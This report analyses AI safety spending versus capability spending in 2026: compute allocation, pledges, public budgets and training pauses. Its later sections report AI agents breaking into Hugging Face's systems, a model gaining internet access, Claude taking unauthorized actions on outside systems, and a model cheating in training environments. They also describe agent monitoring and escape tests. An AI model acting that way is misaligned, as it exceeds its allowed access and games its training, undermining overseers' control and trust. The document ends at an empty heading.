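# Advancing Powerful Technologies or Guarding Against Their Worst Dangers: What Societies Pay and What They Give Up

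## What makes spending on safety a real trade-off

A company that develops artificial intelligence depends on compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It can use its chips to earn money by answering customers' questions and writing their code, to train a stronger model, or to run safety experiments, such as tests of whether a model deceives the people who oversee it. The same chips can do only one of these jobs at a time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of AI development based on this fact, in which compute used for safety research neither serves customers nor brings a stronger model closer.

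When a technology is both valuable and dangerous, societies face a choice between advancing it and guarding against its dangers. Virologists can spend a year on a new technique or on preventing laboratory leaks, and a government can subsidise new reactors or inspect old ones. Almost everyone agrees that the dangers deserve attention, but it is harder to establish whether companies, governments and voters will give anything up to deal with them. Asking that question properly requires a few definitions.

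Diversion means moving resources from advancing or selling a technology to studying, reducing or defending against its dangers. Money is the easiest resource for outsiders to count. Compute is scarce at the leading AI companies, which order it a year or more before they use it. Skilled researchers who spend a year looking for flaws in a model do not spend that year making it more powerful. Time is also a resource, because a company that holds back a product loses months of sales and perhaps its lead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, as The Indian Express reported in *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI*.

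Some of the diverted resources go to risk research, which studies how dangerous a technology is and in what way. Some go to safety work on the technology itself, such as designing a reactor that shuts down without an operator or an AI model that refuses to help build a weapon. Both count as safety research. The rest go to defensive capacity, which includes vaccines, detection systems, secured software and other means of preventing, withstanding or recovering from harm outside the laboratory.

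Slowing a technology down counts as diversion only to the extent that it moves resources into safety. Some proposals call for "pacing", or deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI improves. The think tank IFP suggests that once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, policy should push compute and talent out of it and into wider use of AI, safer models or a more resilient society. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the example of a rule requiring companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. Such a rule would leave little compute for capability research (work that makes AI systems more powerful), but most of the compute would go to customers, and only the part moved into safety research would count as diversion.

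### Opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a resource is the value of the best alternative use its owner gives up, which can differ greatly from the resource's price. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is nearly seven dollars of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. With customers waiting, chips that cost $1 million to run might have earned close to $7 million, and those lost earnings are a better measure of the cost of lending the chips to safety researchers. This is a rough upper estimate, because the ratio is an average and the next customer is probably worth less than existing ones.

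The opportunity cost can also be close to zero, as when a company lends out a chip that would otherwise have stood idle. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and reports that customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, so its trade-off looks real. But the company can rent extra capacity at short notice, at a higher price per unit, and when that capacity is available, diverting a chip costs no more than renting a replacement. Anthropic also warns investors, as Gan notes, that it may end up holding infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. If chips built for training cannot serve customers, lending them to safety researchers loses no sales.

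### From endorsement to sacrifice

Many public commitments to safety require nobody to give anything up. *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (Fox, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which 75 percent of American adults preferred safe AI development to racing to build extremely powerful AI first, but adds that the public does not care enough to put the issue on the political agenda. Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, but their recommendation was not binding.

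In a pledge, a funder promises a stated amount of its own resources. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping AI far more capable than people under human direction. Spending occurs when resources are actually used, whether or not anyone pledged them. It is a sacrifice only if it displaces something the spender valued. Spending on safety is a real trade-off when it diverts resources from another use and the spender gives up something identifiable that it would otherwise have had.

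A company can have a legal duty to consider the public interest without having to spend any particular amount on safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public, explains that as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. This duty lets directors forgo profit but doesn't specify how much. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and concludes that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own. His reading is plausible, but companies write a prospectus to attract investors and protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording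 is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure.

### Four tests

Four questions separate a costly trade-off from the cheaper things that resemble it.

1. **What did the payer give up?** There has to be something one can point to: revenue, a release date, a research project, a lead over a rival. The answer is murky when the work does double duty. The AI Futures Project expects regulators to struggle to tell safety research from capability research, because companies know far more than their inspectors and because most projects are a mixture. Its remedy is publication. A company that used its published safety compute to improve its products would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.
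2. **Would the spending have happened anyway?** A law, a contract or an insurer may already require it. Nobody can observe the world in which the payer felt no concern about the danger, so the evidence is indirect: earlier budgets, contract terms, and what comparable companies spend without professing any special worry.
3. **How large is it against the whole pool?** A large sum can be a small share, and the share can shrink while the sum stands still. If a company's stock of chips doubles every six months, as Gan assumes in his calculations, then a fifth of today's stock is a twentieth of next year's.
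4. **Does it survive when the cost rises?** Caution is cheap while there is little to lose by it. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month in which it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, as the newsletter essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. The timing does not prove that money drove the change. It does show why a promise made when a company was small needs checking again when the company is large.

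Two imaginary companies each spend $100 million on compute to test their AI models. The larger has a computing bill the size of Anthropic's, which was $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026. It uses the $100 million to check that its model follows instructions and keeps clients' data private, because banks and hospitals will not sign contracts without such checks. This spending fails on all four questions. The company gives up very little, since the tests win the business that pays for them, and it would have run them even if it had no concern about catastrophe. The $100 million is 1.1 percent of its computing bill for six months, or about two days' worth. The company would also cut the checks back if customers stopped asking for them.

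The smaller company spends $500 million a year on compute. It takes a fifth of its chips away from paying customers, who go on a waiting list, and uses the chips to look for signs that its next model would hide its aims from its developers. No customer or law requires this. A year later, a rival releases a better product and every chip is worth more in sales than before, but the company keeps those chips on safety research. Here the same $100 million is a real trade-off, because the company gives up sales for safety.

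Real cases will usually be messier, since a trade-off can be both costly and small. If the larger company took $100 million of chips away from customers to run the smaller one's experiments, it might lose several hundred million dollars in revenue even though it had moved only about one percent of its pool.

The tests measure willingness to pay, so a payer can pass all four and still waste the money. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes. Failing the tests is not grounds for criticism either. Fox recommends government funding for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) partly because it is relatively cheap, and a society that can reduce a grave danger at little cost ought to do so. But that spending won't show the society what it would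 do if the cost were large.

### Safety work that customers pay for

The larger company in the example has found that customers will pay for safety, and it does nothing wrong by acting on that. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Fortune that businesses want models that are easily controlled and understood, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He also considers such models necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right about the customers, a good deal of safety work is ordinary product development and involves no sacrifice.

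Companies also have a commercial motive to spend on safety because it can help them avoid losses. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that dangerous abilities may come to light only after release, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense". Spending on testing to avoid that expense is similar to buying insurance.

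A company may benefit from keeping a product off the market. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too risky for public release. In *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called this stance unusual for a company that was reportedly preparing to sell shares, but thought it could benefit the company in the long run. Withholding a product can both reduce sales and improve a company's reputation. Whether the company makes a sacrifice depends on the balance between these effects, which outsiders seldom have the figures to calculate.

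The commercial motive for spending on safety has a limit, though it is hard to say exactly where. Customers pay for reliability they notice, such as a model that doesn't delete their files. They have much less reason to pay extra for protection against a catastrophe that would fall on everyone, including people who bought from a competitor. The four tests are most needed for judging spending on this second kind of protection.

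### State risk and step risk

Giving up time differs from giving up money because delay changes the danger itself, sometimes for the worse. State risk builds up with each month spent at a given level of technology. The usual example is an asteroid strike. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that as long as nobody can deflect a large asteroid, the chance that one will have hit the Earth is higher by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk comes with each advance to a new level, however fast or slowly people make it. Training a model stronger than any before it is an example, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. *State vs. step risk* credits the distinction between the two risks to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

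With a state risk there is a standing reason to hurry towards whatever would end the exposure. With a step risk there is no general presumption for or against delay. The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. In a simplified form of the accounting in Gan's second paper, with no safety research at all, the total danger H over a period of development is

H = (h₁t₁ + h₂t₂ + …) + (k₁ + k₂ + …)

where t is the number of months spent at each level of technology, h is the danger per month at that level, and k is the danger of the step up to it. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−H). Slowing down makes every t larger and leaves every k as it was. So a slowdown in which nobody learns anything raises the total.

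The case for delay therefore depends on what people do with the extra months. Gan treats safety research as building a stock of knowledge that scales down every later h and k. In his worked scenario, full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. A twelve-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, adds 0.018 in state risk, but the knowledge gained cuts the later danger to 0.49. Together these give a probability of about 40 percent. Gan took both percentages from the AI Futures Project's illustrative judgments and chose the speed of learning to fit them, so the model assumes this reduction rather than predicting it. The example does show that an early pause adds little state risk, because the early model is not very dangerous. Pausing when a much more powerful model already exists would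 add far more, although researchers might also learn more from studying that model.

How much a society loses by delaying depends on how the danger divides between state risk and step risk, and the sources differ on this. The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest step risk. Gan assumes an even split, because a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions.

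The trade-off also depends on the risks from other technologies. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) start from the common argument that technical progress has raised the risk of a civilisation-ending catastrophe, so concern for the long term favours slowing down. They analyse state risk and transition risk separately, and according to Gan, they show in a later version that faster development can lower cumulative risk when standing still is not safe. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* applies similar reasoning to AI that surpasses human abilities. Such a system might reduce most other dangers, including those from synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, so postponing it leaves people exposed to them for longer. On this argument, delay tends to lower total risk if the danger from AI is high relative to all the others combined, and otherwise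 to raise it.

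## What companies, governments and donors spend on AI safety

No accounting rule requires AI companies to report what they spend on safety. Companies report their spending on compute, research staff and marketing, and these totals include the cost of safety work without listing it separately. Governments publish the budgets of the institutes that test AI models, and donors announce grants, but both sums are small compared with what the companies spend. This section starts with Anthropic because it has published both its compute bill and an estimate of how much of its research compute goes to safety.

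### Anthropic's compute bill

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That was three times the 2024 figure and more than half of the company's $12.65 billion in operating expenses. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026), citing the October prospectus, reports that compute and infrastructure spending rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026.

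The prospectus has no line for research compute, so outsiders estimate it by subtraction. Tom's Hardware starts with the $8.95 billion total and subtracts $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and up to $640 million for people who use Claude free of charge. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Paying customers account for at most 27 percent, because the cost of serving them can include expenses other than compute.

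The same subtraction for the first half of 2025 leaves about $1.2 billion, or just over half of that period's much smaller bill. Spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold in a year, while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled. Because chips were scarce, the shift towards research was a real choice. These figures do not show how much of the extra research concerned safety.

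Before the prospectus appeared, estimates of Anthropic's spending relied on leaks. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, inferred total expenses of $9.7 billion for 2025 from press reports of a projected $5.2 billion loss on $4.5 billion of revenue. The reported operating expenses were about 30 percent higher. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since the projected loss left out items such as depreciation. Epoch's estimate of how the compute was divided was closer. According to Gan, Epoch estimated that about 60 percent of Anthropic's 2025 compute spending went to research, and the prospectus implies that at least 62 percent went to uses other than serving paying customers. Companies that have not filed accounts can be judged only from similar outside estimates, and those totals could be just as far off.

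### The 6 percent estimate

About 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week went to safety work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The week ran from 13 to 20 July, Mint reports in *AI's role in building AI surging*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that AI companies measure how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), and how the companies allocate compute. The 6 percent figure comes from the third measurement.

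To produce such a figure, someone has to decide what each computing job was for. Gan notes that the estimate relies on "best-effort labels" and that Anthropic plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's ordinary accounts therefore don't sort jobs into safety and capability research, so the labels had to be reconstructed afterwards.

Jobs that serve both safety and capability are hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions more closely, for example, makes it both safer and a better product. Anthropic counted compute as capability work when it advanced both equally, and Soni reports that the company therefore calls its figures conservative. That is fair for the evenly balanced jobs, but the rule doesn't settle how to classify jobs that lean one way, which a researcher may sincerely describe as safety work when a rival company would call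 them product development.

A single week is also a small sample. Suppose a company's safety jobs use 6 units of compute out of 100 in a normal week. If the company starts a large training run that adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4 percent, even though nobody has cut safety work. A round of safety tests before a product release would raise the share. Judging whether 6 percent is typical would require a longer series of measurements, and Anthropic plans to publish its measurements regularly.

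Safety's share was higher, at about 12 percent, in research carried out by AI. If 12 percent of the compute in AI-driven research went to safety and the average for all research was 6 percent, the rest of Anthropic's research must have had a share below 6 percent. The two figures also limit how large AI-driven research can have been. With a the fraction of research compute used by AI-driven research, and r the safety share in the remaining research,

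0.12a + r(1 − a) = 0.06

AI-driven research can have used at most half of the compute, since safety's share of the rest cannot be negative. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the rest was 4 percent. This calculation treats the rounded percentages as exact, but it gives a reason to watch both numbers. The overall safety share could rise simply because AI was doing more of the research, without anyone deciding to give safety a higher priority.

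Anthropic also spends compute on monitoring its own AI agents. About 30,000 of them were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitoring system screened every action before the agent took it. A separate system reviews completed actions and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, according to Mint, and people look at about 50 of the most serious cases. This monitoring protects against the kind of harm studied in safety research, but a company could reasonably count the cost as safety, computer security or ordinary operations, so its total for safety depends on how it classifies the same work.

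Anthropic produced the 6 percent figure, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it. The company plans to let independent evaluators work inside it, with data access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and wants them to monitor such measures. They could check the labels on a sample of jobs, which would be more informative than another self-reported percentage.

### From a percentage to a sum of money

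The accounts and the estimate can be combined into a rough dollar figure:

safety compute = compute for training, research and internal use × safety share

= $5.93 billion × 0.06 ≈ $356 million for the first half of 2026

That is about 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute bill for the period, or roughly $14 million a week. If the pattern held for a year, the company would spend about $710 million. But the bill was rising fast and reached $5.56 billion in the second quarter. At that quarter's rate, the same percentages give close to $900 million a year.

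The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- **The week was typical.** The July sample falls just after the six months that the accounts cover. If the true average was 3 percent, the sum for the half-year would be $178 million, and at 9 percent it would be $534 million.
- **The categories match.** The $5.93 billion includes everything Anthropic's staff do with Claude at work, and some of that is probably not AI research. If only half of it was, the estimate also falls to $178 million.
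- **Compute costs the same everywhere.** Anthropic uses several kinds of chip under different contracts. Six percent of computing power could be more or less than 6 percent of the cost if safety researchers tend to get older or cheaper machines.
- **The labels are right.** This is the hardest assumption to check from outside.

The result is a rough estimate of a few hundred million dollars for six months. It covers only research compute, and leaves out safety researchers' salaries, the cost of running filters while customers use a model, and any revenue Anthropic lost by delaying a model.

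Applying the same 6 percent to the first half of 2025 gives about $72 million, though there is no evidence that the share was 6 percent then. Safety compute could have grown from $72 million to $356 million without any change in priorities, because the research budget grew fivefold. A large increase in a company's announced safety spending may therefore reflect only the company's growth.

The published figures do not show how much of the $356 million was a sacrifice, or what Anthropic gave up. The same chips could have earned up to about $2.4 billion serving customers at the company's average return. But Anthropic might otherwise have used them for capability research, in which case it gave up progress towards its next model. Some of the safety work probably helped to sell Claude, so the company would have done it anyway.

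Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand. A company with that much cash can hire every safety researcher who is willing to join, but deciding how many of its scarce chips to give them is harder.

### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Other large developers disclose less. Gan cites Epoch estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025, but these figures don't separate safety research from capability research. For his own model, Gan assumed that safety takes 5 percent of all compute, and the only company figure he cites for comparison is Anthropic's sample week. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, report research and development spending for their whole businesses, which include far more than AI, and don't list AI safety separately.

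Outsiders have tried counting people instead of spending. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimates that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner on that route carries around 300 passengers, which suggests a few hundred people. She writes that investment in safety roles looks "like a rounding error" beside the money spent on making systems more powerful.

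Her description is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's 6 percent, which is small but well above a rounding error. Both can still be right because they measure different things. A team of 50 running large experiments can use more compute than 500 people who review policies and answer reports of misuse. Job titles are also a poor guide to what people do. An engineer whose title doesn't mention safety may build monitoring software, while a "trust and safety" team may spend its time on spam.

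Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune that year that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. His count drew on inside knowledge but left out people working on everyday safety, and OpenAI has grown and reorganised since. Google DeepMind's team for the same kind of research reported in 2024 that it had grown by 39 percent the year before and by 37 percent so far that year. Without the number of staff, these growth rates give little indication of how much the company was spending. No comparable count is available for Meta.

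Publications offer another indirect measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety* used a language model to estimate, from the titles of research by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the probability that each work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. The study rounded each safety probability to a yes or no and estimated how the share of safety work had changed over time at each company. The sample had 86 Anthropic blog posts, 233 DeepMind papers and only 59 OpenAI blog posts spread over a decade, so reclassifying one OpenAI post would change the company's overall safety share by almost two percentage points.

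According to the study, the DeepMind share better reflects how researchers spend their time, but the companies should not be compared directly because listing a paper in an index is different from putting a post on the front page of a company website. Publication counts are also a doubtful measure of any company's spending, because companies keep their most valuable capability research secret. They have good reasons to publish safety work, which can help other developers and improves their own reputation. A company could therefore publish mostly safety papers while putting most of its compute into capability research.

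### The 20 percent pledge and the one-third call

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it then had to safety work. This remains the best-known pledge of compute for safety. The company set up a team called Superalignment to do the work, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike.

The pledge could be read in at least two ways. OpenAI could have met it by reserving a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years, or by giving the team a total equal to a fifth of one year's computing, which is about 5 percent of the 2023 level in each of the four years. Both readings base the promise on the company's 2023 computing stock. If that stock doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a tenth of one percent of the company's compute after four years. OpenAI may have grown more slowly, but the share would shrink at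 any plausible growth rate.

OpenAI appears not to have delivered even this. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the company never came close to giving the team a fifth of its compute and repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike both left that month, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get the compute it needed and that safety had taken second place to new products. These accounts come from people who were unhappy with the company, and OpenAI has published no figures that would settle the matter. Still, the two separate accounts agree, and OpenAI could easily have shown that it kept its promise if it had.

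OpenAI continued to fund safety research after the team closed. But it broke its pledge, so the 20 percent figure should not be included in a table of what companies spend.

Companies make much firmer promises to their suppliers. Anthropic's contracts require it to pay Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion over several years, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Both suppliers can sue for that money. No one at OpenAI had a contract guaranteeing the Superalignment team's chips, and outsiders couldn't sue for them either.

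Bengio and his co-authors called on both large technology companies and public funders to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's $5.93 billion research budget for the first half of 2026 would have been almost $2 billion, more than five times the estimated $356 million it spent on safety. The true gap is probably smaller, because that estimate may not cover ethical use, and Anthropic may have labelled some relevant work as capability research or left it out of its research budget. Even so, these differences probably don't explain the whole gap between 6 percent and 33 percent.

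Recent commitments have not included numerical targets. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 and promised to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, with internal teams, outside auditors and a board committee to check the controls. The accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, as Gan points out, so a company can comply fully without shifting any chips to that research.

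### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute, funded by the British government, is the largest public institute that tests advanced AI, with a budget of about £66 million (close to $90 million) a year. Its technical staff test companies' models for dangerous abilities, and it also pays for research elsewhere. The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has about $10 million a year. The US government created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

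Anthropic's compute bill averaged about $49 million a day in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the company spends the British institute's annual budget in less than two days and the American one's in about five hours. This comparison exaggerates the difference in what they can achieve, because a testing institute does not have to train its own frontier models. It can examine a model that cost billions to build for a tiny fraction of that sum, if the company gives it access. The gap matters more for hiring. A public institute with $10 million competes for researchers against companies that can pay them far more, and a few dozen experienced people would use up its whole budget.

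The more direct comparison is with what governments spend to speed up AI development. In the United States the leading example is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order requires the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train AI models that accelerate research. The following month, the department announced more than $320 million of investment in the mission, or 32 times the American institute's annual budget.

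The ratio is rough, because the $320 million was announced for a set of projects, while the $10 million is a yearly budget. Much of the Genesis money pays for using AI in fields such as energy and materials, rather than for making the most advanced general models more powerful. Other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA, also fund work on reliable AI that the institute's budget doesn't include. A full account would shrink the ratio but probably not reverse it, since research on reliability is only a small part of federal AI spending.

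Britain spends more on its institute than the United States does, but it too has committed more money to computing than to its institute. In June 2025 the government promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, enough to run the institute for eleven years. Only part of that sum counts as advancing AI, because the machine will also serve climate science and medicine, and safety researchers may use it. Both governments have given up very little to fund their institutes, since the British budget is a small part of public spending and the American one is smaller still.

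### Donors

Philanthropic totals are easy to inflate, because donors announce cash, shares, computing credits and intentions in the same language.

Cash grants are the easiest spending to count. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has for years been one of the main private funders of AI safety research outside the companies. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. By the estimate above, Anthropic uses $40 million worth of compute for safety research in about three weeks. The grants may still matter more than their size suggests, because they pay for people who do not work for an AI company and can criticise one.

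The largest figures come from company shares. When OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received a stake of about 26 percent, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. The foundation also said it would commit $25 billion to health research and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning protection against the dangers that AI creates. The announcement gave no split between the two and no deadline for spending the money. Neither figure should be counted as annual safety spending, because the $130 billion is the value of an asset and the $25 billion is a planned commitment that includes health research.

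The foundation's stake in OpenAI also creates a conflict of interest that a donor holding government bonds would not face. The foundation becomes richer when investors expect OpenAI to sell more powerful AI, and it would have less to give to safety work if caution reduced the company's value.

Computing credits come closest to the resource that researchers lack. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside research on keeping AI under human control, and Amazon's cloud business offered credits alongside the grants. A credit's face value is what a customer would pay for the same computing, but it costs the provider far less if the provider has idle machines, and the researcher still gets the full benefit.

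Governments, companies and charities all contribute to the Alignment Project, and each may list its contribution as its own spending. Adding the project's total funding to the institute's budget, the donors' announcements and the companies' figures would count some of the money two or three times.

### Why the ratios differ so much

Claims about how many dollars the world spends on AI capability for each dollar it spends on safety range from single digits to many thousands. One can calculate almost any of these ratios from the figures above.

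| Comparison | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|
| Research budget that Bengio and co-authors call for: everything else to safety and ethical use | 2 to 1 |
| Anthropic's AI-driven research in the July week: other work to safety | 7 to 1 |
| All of Anthropic's research compute in the July week: other work to safety | 16 to 1 |
| Anthropic's whole compute bill, first half of 2026, to its estimated safety compute | 25 to 1 |
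| First Genesis Mission investments to one year of the American institute | 32 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute bill, at an annual rate, to one year of the American institute | 1,800 to 1 |
| Anthropic's compute contracts to one year of the American institute | 80,000 to 1 |

The last row divides roughly $800 billion of compute contracts, a total Tom's Hardware added up from the prospectus, by one year of a small agency's budget. The result is striking but almost meaningless, because some of the contracts run until 2036 and much of the capacity will serve customers. In the 1,800 to 1 ratio, both figures at least cover a single year, but it compares a private company's entire compute bill with a public agency's budget and ignores the company's own safety research.

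The definition of safety matters as much as the choice of budgets. If only a quarter of the work behind Anthropic's 6 percent dealt with catastrophic dangers, and the rest with everyday problems such as a model giving bad medical advice, the ratio for catastrophic risk would be about 66 to 1. If safety instead included all work on following instructions, protecting private data and blocking misuse, and this came to 20 percent of research compute, the ratio would fall to 4 to 1. Both shares are invented, but both could describe the same company at the same time, under different definitions of safety.

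People who want to show that AI safety is neglected tend to define safety narrowly and measure AI spending broadly, and companies defending their record have reason to do the opposite. The 16 to 1 ratio is the most useful in the table for judging whether a company gives anything up for safety, because the company could have used the same chips for either kind of research that week. The ratio would be more useful if Anthropic separated the safety work its customers demand from the work nobody outside the company would have paid for.

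## Paused training and withheld AI models

During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped part of their training or held back a model, citing safety or security. Most of these delays lasted only weeks, but that can matter in this industry. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the company's six-week delay in training its next model "very substantial" because leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead of its closest rival would lose almost half its lead in six weeks if the rival kept working at full speed.

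The pauses affected two stages of training. In pretraining, which comes first, a model learns from an enormous body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks such as writing software and receives rewards for success. A company can pause either stage and keep selling its finished models, so it loses little revenue at first.

### OpenAI's summer pauses

In July, OpenAI discovered that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service that its training runs depended on, then restored it under tighter restrictions. It also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

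A second concern arose on 7 August. Early tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might reach the "Critical" level of OpenAI's risk framework, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident, but OpenAI moved it to more secure computers and delayed parts of its development and release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading AI company had previously committed to delaying one of its models because of the model's hacking ability.

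OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The hold lasted at most 39 days, counting from 20 July. On 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs, but it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release.

These restrictions did not leave many chips idle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and made up about 85 percent of the drop. If A is the earlier Astra allocation and B is everything else in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, then

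0.172B ≈ 0.85 × 0.592A, so B ≈ 2.9A

Astra therefore had about a quarter of these chips before the restrictions, and the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI gave up progress on its strongest model, but its researchers used most of the freed chips for other training and experiments. The loss over the whole summer was larger, because the July shutdown had already sharply reduced reinforcement learning.

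Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips used for Astra's reinforcement learning experiments ran tests of the new security and safety measures. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring requires roughly 20 percent as much compute as the model activity it monitors, and it will need this compute for as long as the monitoring continues.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This pause covered both the training and internal use of its most capable models. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day at customer prices, so losing the best models probably slowed research well beyond the paused training runs. Older models may have filled part of the gap.

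After its September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that an earlier pilot review had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the patches.

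Because of the two pauses, OpenAI's biggest training run could have been active for at most 23 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, from 28 August to 20 September. This assumes that the second pause covered that run.

On 28 September, with training still paused, OpenAI halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned the public release for October. OpenAI could still sell the original Astra, so it gave up only whatever extra sales the better model would have brought.

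### Anthropic's engineers and training environments

In early April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security, months before it disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and paused most new product features, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers were away for two to three months, Anthropic diverted 25 to 38 years of engineering work from its products.

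Anthropic also froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month that spring. An environment is a practice task and the program that scores it, and a badly built one can teach a model to cheat. The company found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments it was using and reinstated those only after repair. In February it had discarded three days of training on an early version of Mythos after noticing signs of cheating.

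After disclosing in July that Claude had taken unauthorized actions, Anthropic stopped using its higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks. It told Axios that it needed the time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, though some high-risk environments remained out of use.

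### Delayed models at Anthropic and Meta

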